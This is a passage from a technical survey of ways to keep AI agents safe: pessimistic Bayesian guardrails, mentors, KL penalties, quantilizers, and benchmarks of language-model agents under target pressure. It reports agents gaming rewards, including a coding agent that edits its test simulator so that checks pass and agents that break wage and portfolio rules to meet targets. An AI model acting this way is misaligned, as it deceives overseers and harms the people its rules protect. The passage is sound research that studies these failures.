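| Average over beliefs | Zero at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally lower than with the true probability |
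| First bound | Low | Low, because it rejects most actions |
| Second bound, α near 0 | Low, even at higher C | Low, because it rejects almost all actions |
| Second bound, middling α | Similar to the average over beliefs, sometimes higher | Similar to the average over beliefs, sometimes lower |
| Second bound, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects anything | Higher up to a point, but early deaths reduce it at C = 0.1 |

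Even agents that knew the risk exactly still died at C = 0.1, because a 10% risk at every step compounds to a 93% risk over 25 steps. Between the extremes, the second bound was not consistently better than a simple average, and it became reliably safe only by rejecting nearly everything.

In a separate test with random actions and no explosions or rejections, the second bound overestimated the danger far more often than the theory guarantees. But with a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding, and most of the overestimates were for safer arms. In this problem, the arms most likely to explode also have the highest average reward, so the high overall rate of overestimation hid errors on the arms that a reward-seeking agent prefers.

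The experiment is a fairly direct test of caution when dangerous actions give more reward, but it is easy in other ways. The true list was always among the 1,024 possibilities, which are few enough for a computer to update the probability of each exactly, and the guardrail was given the correct definition of harm. An explosion also cut off all further reward. Bengio and colleagues varied how strict the guardrails were, but not how much more reward the dangerous arms gave.

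### Making the worst case computable

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is practical only with very simple collections of models. Researchers have since tried several approximations.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a cautious policy built from recorded data or a simulator. Calculating the policy's highest expected harm under any plausible world model is intractable, so SOOPER uses one model and adds a penalty to the harm wherever that model is uncertain. This gives an upper bound on the worst case. Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm so far to this pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if the cautious policy took over after the action. If the total reaches the harm limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

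This rule doesn't depend on reward. The agent plans in a simulation that stops whenever the rule would apply and credits the agent from there with only a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn. A huge reward beyond that point therefore gives it no reason to go there. Wendl and colleagues state a theorem that, with high probability, every training episode stays within the cost limit. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's error margins are valid. SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than rival methods in two sets of simulated tasks, and the researchers also tested it on real hardware.

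Another approach is to sample a limited number of world models. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) bases its value estimate on the k most pessimistic of these. This works only if the sample includes a model that predicts the disaster. If the robot drew ten models of the tunnel according to its beliefs, there would be a 74% chance that none predicted certain collapse. With 100 models, the chance would be about 5%.

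A third possibility is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior directly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true and also serves as a guardrail, withholding an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above what they would be without it. Training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers, so that it has no incentive to steer events. To deal with approximation errors, they recommend adding safety margins and declining to answer when uncertainty is large.

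They also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous network, one that systematically underestimates harm. The bound is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could increase it a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both factors are small but have not measured them. The guarantee is also relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

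### When the truth is not among the models

All these Bayesian guarantees require the true environment, or something close to it, to be among the models. Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a fair coin to show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the only theories with any prior probability are that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it does so 40% of the time. The posterior comes arbitrarily close to certainty about one theory, then about the other, and keeps switching forever.

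Cohen and Hutter include every computable model. This makes it safe to assume that the true model is among them, but it also makes the computation intractable. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth even if the true theory is missing. Those theories may predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

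Infra-Bayesianism is a more radical alternative. Where there are no grounds for assigning probabilities to hypotheses, it keeps a set of them and judges each policy by the worst hypothesis in the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. In small problems without changing states, the agent lost less in the worst case, relative to the best policy, than classical agents did.

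If the robot treated its three tunnel models this way, it would take the road even if collapse seemed extremely unlikely. That removes the problem of disasters that fall below β, but it doesn't help with a disaster that appears in none of the hypotheses.

### Over-caution and the need for a mentor

The more hypotheses an agent takes seriously, the more likely it is that one of them implies every useful action is harmful. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett, who found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The bandit guardrails had the same problem at low α. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would provide evidence against needlessly pessimistic hypotheses.

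Some outside help seems unavoidable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without prior knowledge or advice, no agent can tell which is which.

They also criticise the kind of performance guarantee Cohen and Hutter give. It compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already ruined everything can count as a success, since the mentor couldn't do better from there. The result on precedent partly addresses this criticism by showing that a first catastrophe is unlikely, but only if β is high enough.

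A mentor isn't enough either if the agent has no sound way of deciding when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. They can avoid this if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and advice carries over between similar situations. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x may lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

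L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. Their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. As time goes on, both its rate of asking and its total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, go to zero. It needs no posterior over world models, and it never observes how well its actions pay, so a high reward cannot tempt it.

The 2025 paper adds reward and proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even when some mistakes are irreversible. But learning can be extremely slow. If each situation is described by n numbers, the bound on total reward lost over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). When n is 10, halving the bound on the average loss per step takes about four million times as many steps.

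## Staying close to trusted behaviour

A careful human driver follows many rules that nobody has written down. An agent that behaves much like this driver will tend to avoid the same harms, including ones its designers never thought of. This approach needs a trusted policy and a measure of how far the agent departs from it, but no list of dangers, record of accidents or collection of world models.

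Suppose a careful operator sends the delivery robot by footpath on 90% of trips, by road on 9% and through the tunnel on 1%. The average reward is 4.24, and there are 2.9 accidents per 1,000 trips. A robot that copies the operator exactly has the same accident rate, however high the tunnel's reward is. To earn more than the operator, the robot has to behave differently, and the tunnel has the highest reward.

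### How scores and quality come apart

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a trusted policy π₀,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

where the sum runs over all actions. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if π includes an action that π₀ never takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A robot that always takes the tunnel is log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 nats from the operator.

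Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to track what happens when a language model trains against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and the language model then optimised the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score closely followed

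- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the small reward model and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

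Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score at a given KL divergence was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

These failures come from errors in a learned reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether more capable agents exploit rewards that measure the wrong thing more than less capable agents do. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and varied the size of the agents' networks, among other things. In five of the nine, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of these the decline was sudden. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto a highway. Larger networks stopped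 the merging cars altogether, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the passengers in those cars stuck.

Recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons in the training data, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons raise this threshold by only about 2.3 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The theory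 assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed score of outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A random or untrained agent would lack the competence to do this.

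They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe score must contain. Suppose true values run from −1 to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimising an unrelated score typically yields a true value near zero (0.01 in the bound). If even the easiest outcome to bring about is achievable in only one environment in a million, the score must contain at least 2.3 million bits. This assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the values of others, although a version of the theorem allows outcomes in the same group to share a value.

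The other main result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns agents with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a harmless starting policy. Even with very little information about preferences, some combination of score and penalty strength gives a better result than the starting policy. The theorem doesn't include a method for finding that combination.

### A KL penalty gives way as the reward grows

With a KL penalty, the agent maximises

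expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β, the temperature, sets how much reward the agent gives up to stay close. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact solution:

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They compare this to Bayes' rule, with the trusted policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

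With β at 2 and a tunnel reward of 10, the three products before dividing by Z are

- footpath: 0.90 × e² ≈ 6.65
- road: 0.09 × e³ ≈ 1.81
- tunnel: 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48

The robot takes the tunnel on about 15% of trips and has 32 accidents per 1,000 trips. If the reward for the tunnel is 100, the tunnel's product is 0.01 × e⁵⁰, and the robot takes the tunnel on almost every trip.

Always taking the tunnel incurs a penalty of only 2 × 4.6 = 9.2, so a large enough reward outweighs it. To keep the tunnel share at 15% when the reward is 100, the designer would have to raise the temperature to about 34. At that temperature, with a tunnel reward of 10, the robot would barely depart from the operator's behaviour. A fixed penalty per accident has the same problem.

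A fixed limit on the KL divergence works better here. At a tunnel reward of 10, the robot with the penalty is about 0.33 nats from the operator. If the designer sets the limit at 0.33 nats, the tunnel share can't exceed about 17%, however large the reward.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another rule, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it ranks the trusted policy's actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to how often the trusted policy takes each one. When q is 1, it imitates the trusted policy. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always picking the action with the highest expected reward that the trusted policy ever takes.

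For the robot, the top tenth of the operator's trips, ranked by reward, consists of the 1% through the tunnel and 9% by road. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 therefore takes the tunnel on 10% of trips and the road on 90%. Only the ranking matters, so raising the tunnel's reward from 10 to 100 doesn't change these percentages. The table compares the quantilizer with the KL penalty at a temperature of 2.

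| Tunnel reward | Tunnel share, KL penalty | Accidents in 1,000 trips, KL penalty | Tunnel share, quantilizer | Accidents in 1,000 trips, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 32 | 10% | 29 |
| 15 | 68% | 137 | 10% | 29 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 200 | 10% | 29 |

At a tunnel reward of 10, the quantilizer also earns more, 6.4 per trip compared with 5.26. At 100 it earns 15.4, far less than the robot with the KL penalty, which earns almost 100 by always driving through the tunnel.

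The quantilizer's safety bound follows from one inequality. The top share q contains each action at most as often as the trusted policy takes it, and scaling that share up to 100% multiplies frequencies by 1/q. If Q is the quantilizer's policy, then Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a)c(a)

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. The operator has accidents on 0.29% of trips, so the bound for q = 0.1 is 2.9%. The robot's actual rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%, exactly at the bound, because the footpath trips that it drops were harmless.

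The bound holds even if nobody has measured or thought of the harm, so it covers harms that the reward omits. It holds equally well if the tunnel's high reward is an estimation error. If reward and harm are both known and conflict, the bound still limits the harm, though a direct limit on harm would make better use of that knowledge.

No policy with the same guarantee earns more reward than the quantilizer. All the harm might come from a single action, so a policy that meets the bound however harm is distributed across actions can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted policy does. The quantilizer takes the highest-reward actions as often as this limit allows.

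Giving the agent a bonus for choosing common actions doesn't provide this protection. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent maximizing the sum of reward and bonus tends to settle on one action, which may have unlimited hidden harm. If the bonus is 2 × log π₀(a), the robot always takes the footpath when the tunnel's reward is 10, and always takes the tunnel when it is above 13.

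#### How much to optimise

A smaller q gives more reward but a weaker bound. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example that shows why a moderate value can be best. A language model gives one of three answers:

| Answer | Usual frequency | Reward model's score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

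The reward model correctly scores A above B, but it scores the rare answer C slightly above both. Without optimisation, the average acceptability is 0.74. Always choosing the highest-scoring answer gives C and lowers acceptability to 0.4. A quantilizer with q = 0.51 never gives B, and its average acceptability is 0.88. With q = 0.1, it gives C a fifth of the time and the average falls to 0.80. With q = 0.02, it always gives C.

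The robot has a similar threshold. When q is 0.01, the tunnel alone makes up the top hundredth, so the robot takes it on every trip. It then has 200 accidents in 1,000 trips. This is within the bound of 290, but that bound is now too high to be very reassuring.

#### Where the guarantee runs out

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor 1/q can multiply with each action. Suppose the tunnel roof collapses only if the robot drives through three times in a row. The operator does this in one of every million three-trip runs. A robot that quantilizes each trip separately, with q at 0.1, does it in one of every thousand, or 1,000 times as often. Ranking whole plans instead of single trips would bring the increase back down to a factor of 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* similarly extends quantilizing from single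 actions to policies.

The guarantee also ignores unrecorded benefits. Suppose the operator sometimes reports injured pedestrians on the footpath. The quantilizer drops every footpath trip, so those reports stop. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee only if there is a limit on how much better an action can be than its reward suggests. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

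Even when quantilizing has a guarantee, it may not be worth the extra accidents. At a tunnel reward of 10, the robot earns 2.16 more reward per trip than the operator but has 26.1 more accidents per 1,000 trips. If an accident is worse than losing about 83 units of reward, the robot should copy the operator.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards, using networks that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, so an agent that maximised the reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than the reward-maximising agents in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game where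 the theory offered a guarantee. The theory doesn't strictly apply to these networks, because they only approximated a true quantilizer.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL limit restricts rare actions much less than a quantilizer does. Suppose the operator takes some action on one trip in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 100,000 trips. A limit of 0.33 nats lets the robot take it on about 3.5% of trips, or 35,000 times as often as the operator.

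Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show what this permits when a reward model makes occasional enormous errors. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their result depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

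e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

If the trusted policy's scores have a heavy tail, then for any average score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy achieves that score within that limit. The proof raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold x to c/x, for a fixed c. Those scores then contribute at least c to the average, and the KL divergence from the trusted policy shrinks towards zero as x rises.

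Suppose an agent raises its average score by about 10 or more in this way. The score distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a score above x is 1/x², and a light tail if that probability is e^(−x).

| Score threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

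With heavy-tailed scores, the agent gives its usual answers at least 99% of the time and still gets a very high average score. If the high scores are errors and true quality has a light tail, average true quality barely improves. The small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either, because even a tiny share of answers could do great harm.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They add that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

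They found no sign of the catastrophe in the two reward models they tested, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on answers from a language model were roughly normally distributed, which implies a light tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence from the trusted behaviour and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and other sources of reward may behave differently.

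The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on the algorithm, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. Limiting the range of the reward prevents the problem, but replacing KL divergence with another measure of distance may not. When an agent picks at random among answers that score above a threshold, much as a quantilizer does, true quality falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises if the errors have a heavy enough tail. A quantilizer with a very small q could therefore also lose its benefit, though its bound on harm would still hold.

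### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

So far the robot has had exact figures for how often the operator takes each route. In practice, the designer usually has only records of trusted behaviour and a network trained to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an agent that stays close to this network may still behave unlike the people the network imitates.

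Training makes the imitator give reasonable probability to what the operator does, but it doesn't force the imitator to rule out everything the operator would never do. If the operator never takes the tunnel but the imitator gives it a 1% chance, a robot that copies the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the operator.

New situations make this worse. Suppose it snows for the first time, so the records don't show what the operator does in snow. A careful Bayesian imitator has to give some probability to several hypotheses, including that the operator always takes the tunnel when it snows. If this hypothesis has a probability of one in 1,000, the robot can take the tunnel on every snowy trip from then on and diverge from the imitator by a total of at most log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. Each tunnel trip raises the probability the imitator gives this hypothesis,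 so later trips add almost nothing to the total. If the imitator instead gave the tunnel a fixed 1% chance on every trip, 1,000 tunnel trips in a row would add up to 4,605 nats.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. For any program that describes the trusted people's behaviour, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event happens and then pursues reward. If the change adds 20 bits, the second program has at least about a millionth of the first one's weight, and data from before the event cannot distinguish them. After the event, an agent can pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its life while diverging from the imitator by a total of about 14 nats. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring.

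#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. The agent's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to.

The experiments first used a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. The later experiments therefore gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

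With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early in the conversation to establish this pattern, and staying silent after that used very little. It also changed the spacing between lines to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it managed this less consistently.

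With another language model as the judge, the untrained teacher's conversations were rated better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget as in shorter ones. A small average KL divergence per token therefore provides little reassurance if a short burst of unusual behaviour can change the rest of the conversation.

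Silence is harmless compared with a tunnel accident, and the silent policy didn't need a new event to set it off. Cohen and colleagues also trained only three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, and they discarded one of the four because it had not learned to get much reward. The result supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can steer an imitator into simple, unhelpful behaviour, but it doesn't test the full theorem.

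#### A pessimistic imitator

Their remedy is an imitator that applies to people's behaviour the kind of caution that Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent applies to the world. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose it has two hypotheses about the operator in snow:

| Route | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
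|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Road | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Tunnel | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The probabilities in the last column add up to only 90%, and the imitator uses the missing 10% to ask the operator for help.

If the true hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the operator does. Each ratio in the KL formula is then at least as large as it would be with the operator's own probabilities, so

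KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖operator)

Any policy that stays within the limit for the imitator therefore also stays within it for the operator. If the set is large enough, the true hypothesis stays in it with high probability. Requests for help also become rare over time.

Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of imitators might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all its members might overlook the same hypothesis. The method also doesn't make a KL penalty stronger. If the operator actually takes the tunnel on 1% of trips, a penalty with a temperature of 2 still fails to keep the agent out of the tunnel when the tunnel reward is 100.

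### Other distances and the cost of staying close

Total variation distance measures how much probability an agent moves from some actions to others. With a limit of 14 percentage points, the robot could raise its tunnel share from 1% to at most 15%, whatever the reward. But it could also move 14% of its trips to a route that the operator never takes. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation much worse than KL divergence, which stays finite only if the agent avoids every action that the operator never takes. They prove that under a total variation limit, the agent raises the probability of only the actions with the highest expected reward, which are the ones the limit should guard against.

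One can also compare the states that policies reach instead of the actions they choose. A single turn at a junction is a small change in behaviour, but it determines whether the robot ends up in the tunnel. Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw and colleagues, who showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposed comparing how often policies visit each state. This would detect a small change of action with large consequences. Kwa and colleagues say the heavy-tail problem could still arise if the comparison used KL divergence.

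None of these distances measures harm. *MONA* (2025), a paper about reward hacking over several steps, lists this as a weakness of keeping a policy close to a safe starting point, along with the difficulty of choosing how strongly to do so. Staying close to trusted behaviour therefore rules out useful discoveries along with harmful ones. Suppose the tunnel in the example is replaced by a perfectly safe new bridge with a reward of 10, which the operator has used on 1% of trips. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 uses the bridge on only 10% of trips, just as it would the tunnel. If the operator has never used the bridge, the quantilizer never uses it either.

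A quantilizer can still outperform the people it learns from, as the robot does when it earns 6.4 compared with the operator's 4.24. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach would limit what a superhuman system could achieve, and aim for performance that is moderately superhuman and not catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues say that how to reduce risk without giving up capability is an open problem, and suggest that agents might keep learning people's preferences while they operate. The trusted policy can also change. If engineers inspect the bridge and the operator starts using it on half of all trips, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will use it on every trip, and its tunnel allowance will not increase.

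## Language-model agents whose targets reward breaking a rule

Companies can give a language-model agent a job, such as setting wages, managing investments or repairing software, and a target to reach. The target is often a number that a program can check, while the rules for the job are written in the agent's instructions. Specification pressure is the incentive to reach a measured target by breaking a rule that the measure does not enforce.

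Suppose a language model plans the delivery robot's routes. Its instructions forbid the tunnel, and its manager wants an average reward of 5 per trip. The model can meet this target by using the road. If the manager raises the target to 8, the model can't meet it within the rules, because the best average they allow is 6. To reach 8, it would have to send the robot through the tunnel on half of all trips, which would cause about 105 accidents in 1,000 trips. Otherwise it has to report that it can't meet the target within the rules.

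A fixed target affects an agent differently from a reward that it maximises. If the tunnel's reward rises to 100, a model that only has to reach 8 needs the tunnel on about 2% of trips instead of 50%. The pressure to break the rule comes from the gap between the target and the best result the rules allow, and a higher reward for the forbidden option lets the model close that gap with fewer violations.

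Under specification pressure, an agent breaks a rule to fulfil a legitimate request. This differs from a malicious request, in which the user asks the agent to break the rule, and from simple error. A model that forgets the rule may send the robot through the tunnel whatever the target is. To tell error from pressure, a researcher can give the same agent the same task with a target it can reach within the rules. If the violations disappear, the target caused them.

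The target in these situations does not account for the harm, but the agent has usually read the rule, so it has the information to recognise the conflict. Whether it acts on that information depends on its training and its instructions. Developers can train large models with an explicit limit on harm, but the agents in the tests below have no such limit, so nobody can calculate how much temptation they will resist. Researchers therefore put an agent in a tempting situation and record what it does. Over-optimisation during training changes the model, whereas these tests change only its situation.

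An early test of this kind was MACHIAVELLI (2023), a collection of text games in which agents earn reward for achievements. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) write in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* that these achievements conflict measurably with ethical behaviour, and that agents often chose deceptive, power-seeking or harmful actions to get more reward. Jiang and Tang (2026) object in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that game worlds lack the stakes of realistic work. Most newer tests put the agent in a simulated workplace.

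### Raising the target step by step

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, a benchmark of 828 cases in which an agent makes economic decisions. It may manage a portfolio, quote prices for a stock, advise clients, set wages or price deliveries. The agent acts through software tools, so a program can check many of its actions against a rule, such as a legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan a month. Other cases involve deception, discrimination or misuse of private data. Another language model judges three types of violation that depend on wording, and it agreed with human reviewers on 89% of a sample of 92 decisions.

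All eight models broke rules in some cases. GLM-5 had the lowest violation rate, 8.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 10.7%. Most of the others were between 24% and 29%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had the highest rate, 40.6%. These rates leave out cases in which the agent took no action. For example, when users asked GLM-5 to set an illegal wage, it took no action 71% of the time. It broke the rule in 57% of the remaining cases, which is 17% of all these requests.

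The cases come in three versions. In the first, the agent has a performance objective and nobody asks it to break a rule. In the second, the user asks it to break the rule, and in the third, someone else in the scenario, such as a manager, presses it to. Violation rates in the first version ranged from 10.1% to 29.5%. Six of the eight models broke the rule more often when the user asked them to.

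Whether models broke a rule more often when given a target or when asked to break it depended on the rule. One portfolio rule caps the share of a fund that the agent can invest in a single risky asset. None of the models broke the cap when users explicitly asked them to, but given only a return target, GPT-5.4-mini broke it in 92% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. Given only a cost objective, seven of the eight models broke the minimum wage rule in at most 7% of cases, but all eight broke it in at least 44% of cases when the user asked. A model's refusal of a direct request therefore does not reliably predict whether it will follow the same rule when given a target.

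Ling and colleagues found the highest violation rates in wage setting and delivery pricing. They attribute this to objectives that conflict directly with a limit, since cutting labour costs pushes wages towards the floor and raising revenue pushes prices towards the ceiling. The pricing results fit this explanation well. With only a revenue objective, four models broke the price ceiling in 11% to 32% of cases, and the other four in 34% to 98%. The wage results fit less well, because most models rarely broke the wage floor unless someone pressed them to. Much of the high wage-setting rate came from direct requests, unequal pay and the use of protected personal data.

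#### Thirty periods with a matched control

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 consecutive periods, with memory carried over between periods. The performance target rose after every ten periods. In a matched control, the same agent did the same job with the target fixed at its starting level. The table gives violation rates for two jobs, next to the rates from single decisions in which the agent had only an objective.

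| Model | Portfolio cap, single decisions | Portfolio cap, periods 11–20 | Portfolio cap, periods 21–30 | Wage floor, single decisions | Wage floor, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% | 20% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 100% | 60% | 2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 90% | 77% | 7% | 70% |
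| o3-mini | 55% | 100% | 93% | 3% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 67% |

In the first ten periods, no model broke either rule. In portfolio management, the target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. The controls differed only in the target and stayed at 0% throughout, which is strong evidence that the target led to the violations.

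In the wage task, models paid illegal wages only in the last ten periods, when the cost benchmark dropped to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum. Five models did so, while GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash kept to the legal minimum in every run, even though this meant missing the benchmark.

GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 nevertheless broke the portfolio cap on nearly every decision once the target exceeded what they could reach within the cap, so their caution depended on the rule. One possible reason is that training data contain far more about why illegal wages are wrong than about why holding too much of one asset is wrong, but the experiment doesn't test this. Single decisions also gave little warning of behavior over many periods. Qwen3-Max broke the wage floor in 2% of single decisions but in 100% of decisions in the last ten periods.

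Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the jump was sudden partly because the target rose in steps. When the target rose again in period 21, the portfolio violation rate increased for only two models, stayed at 100% for two and fell for the other four. This suggests that the important change was from a reachable target to an unreachable one. But it provides little evidence of how a larger reward would affect an agent, because raising a target isn't the same as increasing the reward for meeting it.

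But in a third job, pricing deliveries, the rising target didn't affect the compliance of seven of the eight models. Ling and colleagues mention this only in a note because they left the pricing runs out of their main table. The long runs also cover only numerical rules, with three random seeds per model, so they don't show whether a rising target would lead to more deception or discrimination.

### Demanding a result or only rewarding it

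Li and colleagues compare two ways of giving an agent a target in ODCV-Bench, which they first released in 2025 and later updated with newer models. In each of its 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in healthcare, the agent works with files and scripts in an isolated computer environment. Its instructions include ethical, legal or safety rules, and its success depends on a key performance indicator. Each scenario has two versions with the same files, tools and rules. The "mandated" version tells the agent to ensure the result, while the "incentivised" version states the target and its importance without ordering the agent to reach it.

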